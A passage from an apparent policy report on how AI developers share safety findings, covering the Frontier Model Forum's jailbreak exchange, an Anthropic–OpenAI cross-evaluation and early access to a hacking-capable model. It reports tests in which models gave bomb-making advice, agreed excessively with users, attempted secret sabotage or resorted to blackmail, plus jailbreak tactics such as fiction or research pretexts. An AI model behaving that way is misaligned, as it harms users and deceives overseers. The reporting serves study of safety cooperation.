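Platforms also stay outside for different reasons. Some lack the security expertise and moderation staff of larger companies (GNET, 2023). A ready-made database could help them, but other platforms wouldn't use one. ISD's *Addressing Illegal Harms on Small and Emerging Platforms* (2025) finds a significant amount of illegal material on smaller and newer platforms, some of which oppose online regulation on principle.

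Platforms outside GIFCT don't necessarily become refuges for extremists. In late 2022, users connected with a white supremacist network began moving from Telegram to TamTam, a messaging app that isn't a GIFCT member, and TamTam removed more than a dozen of their channels. Stabile suggests studying whether close monitoring and public pressure help in such cases. Mitts finds that extremist groups have more trouble keeping official accounts open when several platforms adopt similar rules, although they partly compensate by using unofficial accounts.

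Small members worry about depending on large ones. X reportedly left GIFCT's board in late 2024, and several founding companies have cut their safety staff. If large platforms find less terrorist content, they will add fewer hashes to the shared database, and it will become less useful to everyone else.

### Attackers who can switch targets

A terrorist group that can no longer post on YouTube can try another platform, so when member platforms lower their own risk, they may raise the outsider's risk, $p_3$ in the formula for overall risk. In nuclear power, by contrast, a faulty valve in one plant doesn't become more dangerous when other plants replace theirs.

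Suppose 90 people try to misuse a chatbot, with 30 using each of three developers' models. All three models have the same flaw, so half the attempts succeed. Two developers then share a fix that blocks every attempt. The table shows how many attempts succeed, using invented numbers.

| Situation | Members' chatbots | Outsider's chatbot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody fixes the flaw | 30 | 15 | 45 |
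| Members fix it, and the people they block give up | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Members fix it, and two-thirds of those people switch | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| Members fix it, and all of those people switch | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| All three developers fix it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If everybody switches to the outsider's chatbot, the members' agreement does not reduce total misuse, and it triples misuse of that chatbot. Sending the outsider the fix prevents 15 misuses if nobody switches and 45 if everybody does. A warning to an outsider is therefore most useful against harm that people cause on purpose. For accidents, such as a model deleting a customer's files, the nuclear case is a better guide, and an outsider that misses a lesson is no worse off than before.

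Extremist groups want an audience, which gives them a reason to stay on large platforms. Tech Against Terrorism (2019) lists audience reach among the features that a service needs before terrorists will widely adopt it, along with security, stability and usability. Somebody who wants instructions for a nerve agent needs only a model that can answer correctly. Switching between chatbots should therefore be easier than switching between social networks, if the outsider's model is capable enough.

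Near-universal membership would remove the problem. The nuclear industry achieved it partly because an accident at one company's plant threatened the whole industry, and a company without INPO's approval would have had trouble getting insurance. Social media companies have had weaker reasons to include everyone, since a small platform full of propaganda does little damage to YouTube's business and may even draw away users YouTube doesn't want. AI developers are probably in between. A disaster involving any chatbot could bring strict regulation for all developers, but ordinary misuse of an outsider's chatbot mostly hurts the outsider's reputation.

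Attackers whom the members block will lose the least by switching to the outsider whose model comes closest to the members' own, so that outsider matters most. Members also have the strongest commercial reason to exclude it.

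## Expert assessments of what can be shared, and with whom

Developers have reason to keep safety material within a small group, because sharing it more widely could make competitors' models more powerful, help attackers, reveal trade secrets, or reward companies that contribute nothing. Experts have assessed how serious these risks are for different kinds of material, but most were considering rival governments, mainly the United States and China, rather than rival companies.

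### Material that makes the recipient stronger

The standard example of capability spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. Researchers meant this to make AI systems do what people want, but it also makes them better products. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post about unpublished safety work, says that RLHF made chatbots possible, and that chatbots brought developers revenue and led to more research on capabilities.

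Spillover can also be less direct. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a brief on unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, gives the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Some of this research was done for safety reasons but seems to have helped developers build models that can handle longer texts.

Blomquist and colleagues call this problem the "safety-capability paradox" and sort safety work by how closely it is tied to capabilities.

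| Fairly easy to separate from capabilities | Closely tied to capabilities |
|---|---|
| Tools that detect harmful content | Research on making models pursue the intended goals |
| Tests of safety properties | Tests that require sophisticated AI reasoning |
| Plans for responding to incidents | Improvements in reliability |
| Shutdown mechanisms and access controls | Methods for supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check |

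Guest and Williams would add anomaly detection to the left column, along with methods that stop a model from seeking excessive influence.

Even material in the right column can make an outsider safer. Suppose a technique would cut an outsider's accident risk from 10% to 6% if the outsider's model stayed the same, but it also makes the model more powerful. If the added power multiplies the risk by 1.5, the risk ends up at 9%, still below the original 10%. If the added power doubles the risk, it ends up at 12%.

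Spillover is also only a partial argument for a closed group, because the members' models get stronger too. Excluding outsiders keeps them from using a finding to catch up, but the most advanced AI still improves once the leading developers share the finding with each other. A developer worried about that improvement should probably not share the finding with anyone.

### Leaks, secrets and free riders

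If each recipient of a dangerous test has a 2% chance of leaking it, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is about 8% with four recipients and 33% with 20. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, by Lara Thurnherr, explains that a leaked test could do harm because testers often need special methods to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, and an attacker could use the same methods. Even the results could show a competitor or criminal which lines of research are promising.

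This is a strong argument against publishing such tests, but a weaker one against warning one more developer. Attackers also find many jailbreaks on their own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes a competition that found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. Keeping an ordinary jailbreak secret probably achieves little, though secrecy may matter for the rare one that produces usable instructions for a weapon.

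Trade secrets are a more ordinary obstacle. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* notes that working together on safety may require developers to exchange technical data and give each other access to unreleased models. Developers therefore hedge their promises to share. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company half marks for information sharing because its commitments relied on phrases such as "may" and "aim to". The company also reserved the option to protect proprietary information.

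Self-driving car companies have the same problem. *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), an interview study of people in that industry, found that they regarded safety knowledge as a private competitive advantage rather than a public good. Companies rarely share crash records because the records are expensive to collect and contain much of what a company has learned about making its cars safer. The study suggests sorting this knowledge into public and private parts.

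AI developers may have less to lose from sharing some kinds of safety work. A commenter on the forum post points out that customers have little reason to pay a developer to lower the risk of its AI causing a global catastrophe, because everyone bears that risk whether or not they are customers. They will pay for a chatbot that makes fewer everyday mistakes. A technique for preventing catastrophes therefore has little value as a trade secret unless it also prevents everyday mistakes.

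The last reason for a closed group is reciprocity, which discourages companies from leaving the research to others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the market probably already supplies too little exploratory safety research, partly because the upfront costs are high. But it also mentions the usual case for public research grants, which suggests another solution. If a government pays for the research, the developer can publish it without subsidising its competitors.

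A developer may also gain from helping an outsider that gives nothing back. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet detonation would have endangered Americans too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) uses this precedent to argue that every state has a reason to spread methods for keeping AI under control, since no state benefits when a rival loses control of its AI.

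### Ratings of four kinds of cooperation

The most systematic assessment is *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and 20 colleagues. They picked four areas in which countries had begun to cooperate or prominent voices had called for it, and asked of each whether cooperation could:

- advance the most capable AI in the world;
- help a rival catch up or pull ahead;
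- expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's infrastructure;
- give a partner the opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They answered by reasoning through examples and historical parallels, not by surveying experts or counting past incidents. The table shows their ratings.

| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps a rival | Exposes information | Allows harmful acts |
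|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking a claim about something, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. It reveals little if the parties agree in advance on what to check. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for instance, countries could photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre might still learn about its security, and a partner could build a way to cheat into the verification tools. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools in the open and paying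 people to find flaws in them.

Protocols are written procedures, such as rules for reporting incidents or deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. They got the best ratings because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Their main danger is political, since countries and companies sometimes try to shape standards to suit themselves.

The infrastructure category covers both computing centres and testing software, so its ratings are hard to apply. A partner could use a shared computing centre to train a dangerous model. Bucknall and colleagues think general testing software, such as the British government's Inspect, mostly avoids the risk of exposing sensitive information.

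The risk of sharing evaluations depends on what they test. A test of whether a chatbot makes biased statements reveals little sensitive information, but a test of whether it can help build a weapon may contain expert knowledge about weapons. Good tests can also show developers how to improve a model's performance. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. There are early demonstrations of secure systems that keep test data private during an evaluation.

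Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for rivals to cooperate in, but they don't advise against the other two. They leave out the benefits of cooperation in each area, which is a serious gap for anyone deciding what to share with an outsider. Protocols are safe to share partly because they contain little the recipient doesn't already know, so they may not improve its safety much. The ratings also don't cover jailbreak reports or training techniques, which could directly fix flaws in an outsider's chatbot.

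### Wider access or fewer leaks

Thurnherr considers how much the British and American AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, should tell their counterparts in other countries. For each kind of information, she asks whether it could include a company's secrets, and whether it could advance capabilities or threaten national security if it leaked. She uses the answers to sort the information into three tiers.

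| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Standards for tests and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Early research results, detailed test methods, forecasts of capabilities, test results after a model's release |
| Withhold from the network | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, reports of cyberattacks on developers |

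Wider access has advantages. Institutes that know about each other's work can avoid repeating it, and governments that agree on standards give developers less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. But an institute that passes on too much may lose the information that companies give it voluntarily, leaving it with less to share. A group of developers could have the same problem if members hold back their best findings because they expect the group to pass those findings to outsiders.

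Thurnherr allows that an institute might share its most sensitive material with a few trusted allies. She also warns that too much sharing could create a "monoculture" in which everyone relies on the same methods. An outsider that designs its own test might catch something that all the members of a closed group overlook.

### What an outsider could safely receive

These assessments agree that incident definitions, reporting formats, general testing software and procedures for managing risk look safe to share with any developer. The Singapore Consensus adds carefully defined risk thresholds, the points at which a model becomes dangerous enough to require action. Tools for detecting harmful content or unusual behaviour also seem low-risk, because they contribute little to making a model more powerful. A group would need a reason other than safety to withhold such material.

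Detailed tests for weapons-related abilities are at the other end, and an outsider could receive its score on them without seeing the questions. Research findings are in between, because a finding about honesty might have little spillover while one about reliability has a lot.

None of the assessments rates individual jailbreak reports. By their criteria, however, sharing one privately with an outsider looks low-risk once the sender has fixed its own chatbot, because the report reveals little about the sender's technology. The report may be less useful to a developer that has made its model publicly downloadable, because the developer can't fix copies people already have.

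### Publishing or a private channel

Developers don't always publish material that is safe to share. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from people at the largest developers, and these accounts differ even within one company. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that it published most of its research relevant to human extinction, while Steven Adler, another former employee, had met resistance when publishing work that drew attention to such risks. The *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. An Anthropic employee said the company's policy was to publish safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, but that not everything gets published.

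The post uses the term "safety hoarding" for keeping important research private for commercial gain. According to the post, though, most of the unpublished work is probably due to a lack of time, since a good paper takes a lot of effort. Hoarding could even have some benefits, because a company that can't copy its competitors' safety work has to hire its own safety team, which may understand the methods better. But several teams then spend time solving the same problem, and an outsider may release a model that an existing technique would have made safer.

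In the comments, the post's author suggests that a private channel might still carry work that companies keep from the public for fear of bad publicity. That fear is understandable. One commenter recalls that when Anthropic reported that its model Claude resorted to blackmail in tests, many news articles attacked Claude, although other companies' models might have behaved similarly.

Even then, the private channel can lead a developer to publish less. Suppose a developer makes ten safety findings a year, publishes four and keeps six to itself. After the channel opens, it shares three of the six with members, along with one of the four it would otherwise have published. Members now receive seven findings a year, up from four, while outsiders receive only three.

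The value of a private channel therefore depends on why a finding went unpublished. If the company feared embarrassment, the channel probably reveals something that nobody outside the company would otherwise have seen. If its researchers were short of time, a public place for short, unpolished reports, which the post also recommends, might work better.

Publishing also lets people outside the industry check the work, which no private channel does. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticises an exclusive focus on closed-door testing by a few select organisations. METR, which tests AI models itself, argues that the public deserves to know how developers are limiting the risks they impose on it.

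### Whether outsiders use what developers publish

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies could adopt safety techniques once somebody publishes them. He also writes that responsible practices spread through hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates.

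Amodei has an obvious stake in this conclusion, and a competitor may show interest in a practice without adopting it. His argument also depends on openness, because a practice can't attract recruits who don't know about it.

There is some independent evidence that published methods spread. The clearest case is RLHF, which developers across the industry adopted. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says that companies have extensively refined earlier safety methods, which remain central to the most advanced systems. Testing software has also spread. The international network of safety institutes used Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot in a joint trial, although these institutes are government bodies, not outside developers.

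Written safety policies have also spread. After a few leading developers published theirs, 13 more agreed to do so by a summit in France in early 2025, and a Chinese think tank released a set of safety commitments that 17 companies signed. These are promises, and governments encouraged many of them, so they don't show that the companies' models became safer.

RLHF may also be a misleading example, because it spread at least partly by making models more useful. A technique that makes a model safer but slower or more expensive gives a competitor less reason to adopt it. So the techniques that spread most easily may be the ones that also improve capabilities the most. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives to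 use them.

*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, another forum post, takes this worry further. It argues that without strong policy, cautious developers will adopt new safety standards and slow down, while reckless ones will ignore them and take the lead. The post offers reasoning rather than data, and RLHF is a counterexample because it helped developers move faster. But the post identifies a real limit to sharing. Publishing a safety technique makes careful outsiders that lack it safer, but careless ones may not adopt it until a law or a customer requires them to.

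### How much weight the ratings can bear

Experts disagree about what rivals could achieve together. *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* (Kimmel, September 2026) reports a poll of seven former US officials and six people involved in unofficial AI safety talks, covering 12 possible topics for talks between the United States and China. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials saw a better than even chance of progress on only two topics, nuclear risk and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The poll is weak evidence of expert opinion in general because it had only 13 participants, mostly from Kimmel's own contacts, but it does suggest that the results of such polls depend on which experts are included.

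Agreement between the written assessments is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the assessments aren't independent. Thurnherr is one of Bucknall's co-authors. The Singapore Consensus cites Bucknall's and Blomquist's papers when it says that competitors can share some safety work without losing much. Kimmel took some of his topics from another paper by Siddiqui and colleagues, the Oxford Martin School's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, which looked for common ground in more than 40 policy and company documents.

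Expert judgement is still useful for ranking risks, especially when learning by trial and error could help somebody build a weapon. But a rating of "minimal" isn't a number, so it can't show whether sharing a test would lower an outsider's risk by more than spillover would raise it. To measure that, researchers could record which outside developers adopt a published safety technique and when, then test whether their models become both harder to misuse and more capable.

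## Arrangements in operation: the Frontier Model Forum, cross-testing and early access

The Frontier Model Forum's members have privately exchanged safety material since March 2025. The Forum's publications show how the exchange works, but not how much difference it makes.

### What the Forum's members exchange

The table uses the three categories in Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, with invented examples.

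| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data and other ways to defeat a model's safeguards | A phrase that stops a chatbot from refusing requests |
| Threats | Attempts to break into or manipulate models, and who is behind them | The internet addresses of a group trying to steal a model |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | A new model can break into a power company's network without human help |

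The agreement is deliberately limited to risks to national security and public safety, mainly from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It wouldn't cover a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, for example. An outsider may therefore miss only a few reports, but those reports probably concern the most dangerous flaws.

Before the agreement, the Forum alerted researchers at other firms to jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and to OpenAI's threat reports, which outsiders could also read. The members' lawyers and technical experts took about a year to design the private channel, which can also carry unpublished material. Each member decides what, if anything, to share.

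Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Forum lists nine permitted uses in its May 2026 brief, including better safeguards, new evaluations, and training data that corrects a known safety problem. This rule should limit capability spillover, but the Forum doesn't explain in the brief how anyone would check that members follow it. A researcher who learns how a rival's model works can't forget it when working on a product. The rule also leaves members free to use any time they save to release their models sooner.

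In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It said they had also used the exchange to write guidance on questions about biology or hacking that could come from either a scientist or an attacker, and to build datasets for testing how models answer them. By May, according to the Forum, the exchange had led to concrete safety improvements at member companies.

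Neither report gives any numbers, so outsiders can't tell how many jailbreaks the members exchanged or whether one company supplied nearly all of them. The Forum also has an interest in describing its own project as a success. Its claim that members became safer is plausible, since a company can use a jailbreak report to fix the jailbreak, but outsiders can't judge the size of the improvement.

### Who can join the Forum

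Applicants must be able to build or deploy frontier models. Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines these as general-purpose models that outperform all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. If the best model in wide use a year ago scored 60 on a test and the best one today scores 90, an outsider whose new model scores 70 would qualify. The definition therefore lets in developers several months behind the leaders, including the close competitors whose models attackers would be most likely to switch to.

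The safety criteria are a bigger obstacle. Applicants must publish guidelines, have a process that can stop a release, and publicly acknowledge that frontier models threaten public safety. The Frontier Model Forum also asks for evidence that they support outside evaluations and independent research. These requirements are reasonable for a company that will receive dangerous material, but phrases such as "proven commitment to AI safety" leave room for judgement. Because the members fund the Forum and sit on the board that oversees it, an applicant's competitors may have some influence over whether it is admitted.

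In June 2026, Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee that the members were still Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The Forum had not grown since 2024. This fits Yi's prediction that members who control entry will keep competitors out, but it could also mean that no other company wanted to join.

### What outsiders receive from the Forum

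Outsiders can read the Forum's technical reports and briefs, which include practical advice. Meserole's testimony, for example, advises against letting a single AI agent read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside world, because an attacker could use that combination to steal the data. An outsider can apply this advice without seeing a particular attack, but it can't test its own agent against the attacks the members have collected.

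The Forum has also spent more than $10 million on AI security research and evaluations, and it contributes to public standards. In February it said it wanted to give the wider field some tools that were too sensitive to publish. These would be more useful to an outsider than general advice. In May it was still working on extending the exchange to other frontier companies.

Governments could pass on some of what the members know to outsiders. For example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreed to test models from xAI, which is not a member. If a member told the centre about a new kind of attack, the centre could in principle check xAI's model for the same weakness. A developer without such a relationship, for example a Chinese one, would have to wait for a public notice.

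However, companies worry about what happens to information they give to an agency. Meserole asked Congress to clarify when the public could obtain it. The Forum also warns in its brief that companies will share less if taking part requires them to report to regulators. Both concerns are legitimate, but stronger protection for the companies' information would make it harder for a warning to reach outsiders through the government. The agency could partly solve this problem by publishing a description of the attack without naming the company that reported it.

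There is no documented case of an outsider suffering an attack that the Forum's members had already warned each other about. This is only slightly reassuring, because the outsider wouldn't know about the warning.

### An exchange aimed at outsiders

Unlike the exchange of jailbreak reports, the exchange of information on adversarial distillation is meant to stop certain outsiders from copying the developers' models. According to the April 2026 account in Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want to detect copying attempts, identify who is responsible and block them. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while the other two companies and the Forum declined to comment. Uncertainty about competition law has limited what the companies share.

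The main targets are Chinese companies. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting its model's abilities, and OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work. The account includes no response from the three Chinese companies. The American companies say they can measure distillation attempts by looking for huge numbers of requests, but as of April they hadn't shown how much of China's progress depended on distillation.

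American developers have a clear commercial motive. They are counting on paying customers to help cover hundreds of billions of dollars in data centre and other infrastructure costs. Copies could take those customers away, because most Chinese developers let people download their models for free.

The security argument is that a distilled model lacks the original's safeguards. Meserole told Congress that a hostile government could use such a model for cyberattacks, and that if its developer released it openly, so could anyone else. The developer could add its own safeguards, but it couldn't enforce them on downloaded copies.

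How much the public gains from blocking distillation depends on how long it delays the blocked developer. If the developer needs another year to build a model that is good at hacking, defenders have another year to repair their software. If it instead spends more on computing power and releases an equally capable model only a month later than it would have, the public gains very little, and the main beneficiaries are the American companies whose competitor now has higher costs. The reported facts don't show which case is closer to the truth, and no one has documented any effect on a Chinese developer.

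Blocked developers could also start copying another company's model. If Google and Anthropic close a network of fake accounts, its operators may turn to a company outside the Forum, such as Mistral, which hasn't received a description of the network. That company would lose money, and its model's abilities would end up in a model without its safeguards. It would therefore make sense for the Forum to warn every developer whose model is worth copying.

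The dispute could also make it harder to share jailbreaks. A member that believes DeepSeek is copying its model won't want to help improve DeepSeek's safeguards, even though somebody could misuse DeepSeek's chatbot to hurt people anywhere. Using the same organisation for both exchanges may add to the problem, because outsiders could come to see the Forum as a trade alliance against them rather than a source of safety information.

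### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more open form of cooperation in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's publicly available models, and both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies switched off some of their models' usual external filters so that the tests would measure the models themselves.

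Most of Anthropic's work used an AI agent that pretended to be a user. It held more than 1,000 long conversations with each model, often in invented situations, such as one where a wealth management firm wanted to sell risky investments to a retired widow. A second copy of Claude scored the results without being told which model it was judging. OpenAI's tests included attempts to make Claude reveal a secret password, ignore its instructions or break its safety rules.

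| What the test measured | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Helping users cause harm | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily than the Claude models, while o3 did about as well as the best of them or better |
| Excessive agreement with users | Anthropic | Every model except o3 had some trouble |
| Secret sabotage during an ordinary task | Anthropic | Claude models succeeded more often, mostly because they handled the test's tools better |
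| Resisting jailbreaks | OpenAI | Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Following the developer's instructions when the user's conflict with them | OpenAI | Claude models did best |
| Making up facts | OpenAI | Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more but made more things up |

Some of the failures were serious. When given instructions that encouraged compliance, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed advice on making bombs or planning terrorist attacks after a simple request. Claude Opus 4 did some of the same things but usually needed a more elaborate excuse. The companies had disabled some external filters, so an ordinary ChatGPT user might not have got the same answers.

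Neither company treats the results as a precise ranking. Anthropic had designed its testing software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made mistakes with the software's tools in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI had developed some of its attacks against its own models, which could make Claude look stronger than it was.

The results on refusals show why a second tester is useful. In Anthropic's scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 refused inappropriately less than 1% of the time, while o3 did so in about 4% of conversations. But Claude models could be extremely reluctant to answer OpenAI's factual questions. From Anthropic's test alone, a company would have concluded that o3 was the more hesitant model. Both companies said the exercise helped them, and OpenAI particularly valued being tested in situations its own researchers hadn't considered.

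Publication gave outsiders much of this benefit. A developer reading Anthropic's report could learn that models often gave dangerous answers when a user claimed to be doing research or writing fiction, and try the same excuses on its own chatbot. The report's examples leave out the instructions for weapons, so they are more useful to a developer than to an attacker. Anthropic was also releasing some of its test materials, including SHADE-Arena, the test of secret sabotage, which an outsider could run without asking either company.

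The two companies still learned more than everyone else. They exchanged results before publication, while outsiders had to wait about seven weeks after the testing ended. The delay was a minor disadvantage, because the specific failures were in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It mattered more that no competitor searched the outsiders' models for blind spots. A small developer could ask an independent evaluator to do this, but it might not get the same access to a leading developer's unpublished tests.

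Customers could also use the results, which VentureBeat turned into simplified advice for businesses choosing a model. VentureBeat described both companies' reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, as resistant to jailbreaks. But OpenAI had found Claude less resistant than its own reasoning models, and in one scenario Claude resisted better with reasoning turned off. No published evidence shows whether an outside developer changed a model because of the exercise.

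Bowman and colleagues expected joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety work because they take a lot of organising. They thought releasing test materials would reach more developers with less effort. OpenAI wanted more standardised testing software for future rounds. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a standards body that could perhaps supply it.

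### Early access to a model that finds software flaws

A developer can also choose who gets to use a dangerous model first. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company withheld the model from the public and offered it to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model.

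Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Most participants in Project Glasswing don't compete with Anthropic, so it isn't strictly a selective sharing arrangement. Anthropic provided them with its Mythos model for security work, and they agreed to share what they learned with each other where they could. But four of the participants, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, do build AI models. Mythos is also excellent at programming, so it could have helped those companies with more than security while most of their competitors had to wait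 for it.

In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Anthropic's previous model in an earlier version.

Many of these repairs help people who never had access to Mythos. Everyone who installs Mozilla's fixes for Firefox is safer, but after JPMorgan fixes its own payment software, a similar flaw can remain in another bank's software. Early access therefore helps outsiders most when it goes to organisations that make widely used products. Anthropic's choice of partners partly followed this logic, since most of the companies it named make software or equipment that others rely on.

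Even then, outsiders have to install the fixes. One Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number, and attackers may be able to exploit the flaws until a customer installs the fixes. A company with a large security team can handle a release that large more easily than a small hospital can.

Repairs to open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, came more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. Some maintainers asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Meanwhile, Anthropic held a long list of weaknesses in software that many other organisations used, and a leak would have been dangerous.

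The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, but the evidence is against him. Mozilla's results improved enormously, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. Withholding details of unrepaired flaws is normal practice, because publishing them would help attackers. But Schneier is right that the secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check how much safer the programme has made them.

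### The organisations that had to wait

Anthropic widened access in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Who could get access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | The 11 named partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries |
| 6 October | Security professionals who apply and qualify for one of three levels of access |

European banks were the most prominent organisations left out at first. JPMorgan was the only bank in the initial group, according to S&P Global, and Payment Expert (2026) understood that the group contained no European institutions. Banking Exchange reported that the European Commission looked for a way to let European banks test their systems with Mythos, amid concern that American companies would learn about weaknesses first. Germany's central bank supported the effort. Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank warned that if attackers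 obtained a comparable model, banks without one would be at a structural disadvantage, according to The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic's Mythos*. Anthropic answered that giving Mythos to more organisations would increase the risk of someone using it as a weapon.

The US government also held back the expansion. In late April, it opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations, which would have brought the total to roughly 120, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) and The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials were worried about security and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power. Economic models of closed groups usually assume that the members decide whom to admit, but here a government could delay access for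 an organisation that the developer had accepted.

The June expansion followed several weeks of discussions with the government and included organisations in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of the new organisations' software could be catastrophic, and that for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing organisations by the harm an attack could cause is a sensible way to divide up scarce access, but it puts small organisations last, even if they are easier to attack.

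The effect of the wait depends on when attackers get a similar model. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have one within six to 12 months, so December was the earliest likely date. If attackers get one in December and an organisation needs three months to find and repair its worst flaws, an organisation that started in April or June finishes in time, but one that started in October is exposed for about a month. If attackers don't get one until the following June, the organisation that started in October also finishes in time.

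Organisations on the waiting list could still defend themselves with publicly available models, which find many flaws but miss some of the hardest ones. Anthropic's Claude Security product, which uses one of these models, helped business customers fix more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. No published evidence shows that a European bank suffered a break-in because it lacked Mythos.

The clearest effect was on competition between AI developers. OpenAI gave several large European companies access to its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026) reported that the French developer Mistral had begun working on a model for banks that couldn't use Anthropic's Mythos. The French bank BNP Paribas worked with Mistral. According to heise online's *European answer to Mythos*, nobody had publicly confirmed whether European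 banks had since received direct access to Mythos.

This is the reverse of trade diversion, because Mistral had a chance to gain customers that Anthropic had turned away. The domino theory doesn't fit well either, because being left out encouraged Europeans to build an alternative as well as ask for admission.

Mistral's alternative could make European banks safer, but it also means another company is developing a model with hacking abilities. Anthropic said in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos safely. A much weaker model would add little danger but find fewer flaws for the banks, while one nearly as good as Mythos would leave Mistral with Anthropic's problem of deciding whom to trust with it.

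Mistral probably had reasons for its project besides exclusion. Arthur Mensch, its chief executive, told French legislators that France couldn't let an American model scan its military's source code, because France would become permanently dependent on it. He also called the discussion of Mythos "fear-mongering" and said that other companies' models, including Mistral's, could already find security flaws. Access to Mythos wouldn't have removed his objection to depending on it, so Mistral might have built its own model even if Anthropic had admitted every European bank in April.

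## Standards bodies and rival alliances formed in 2026

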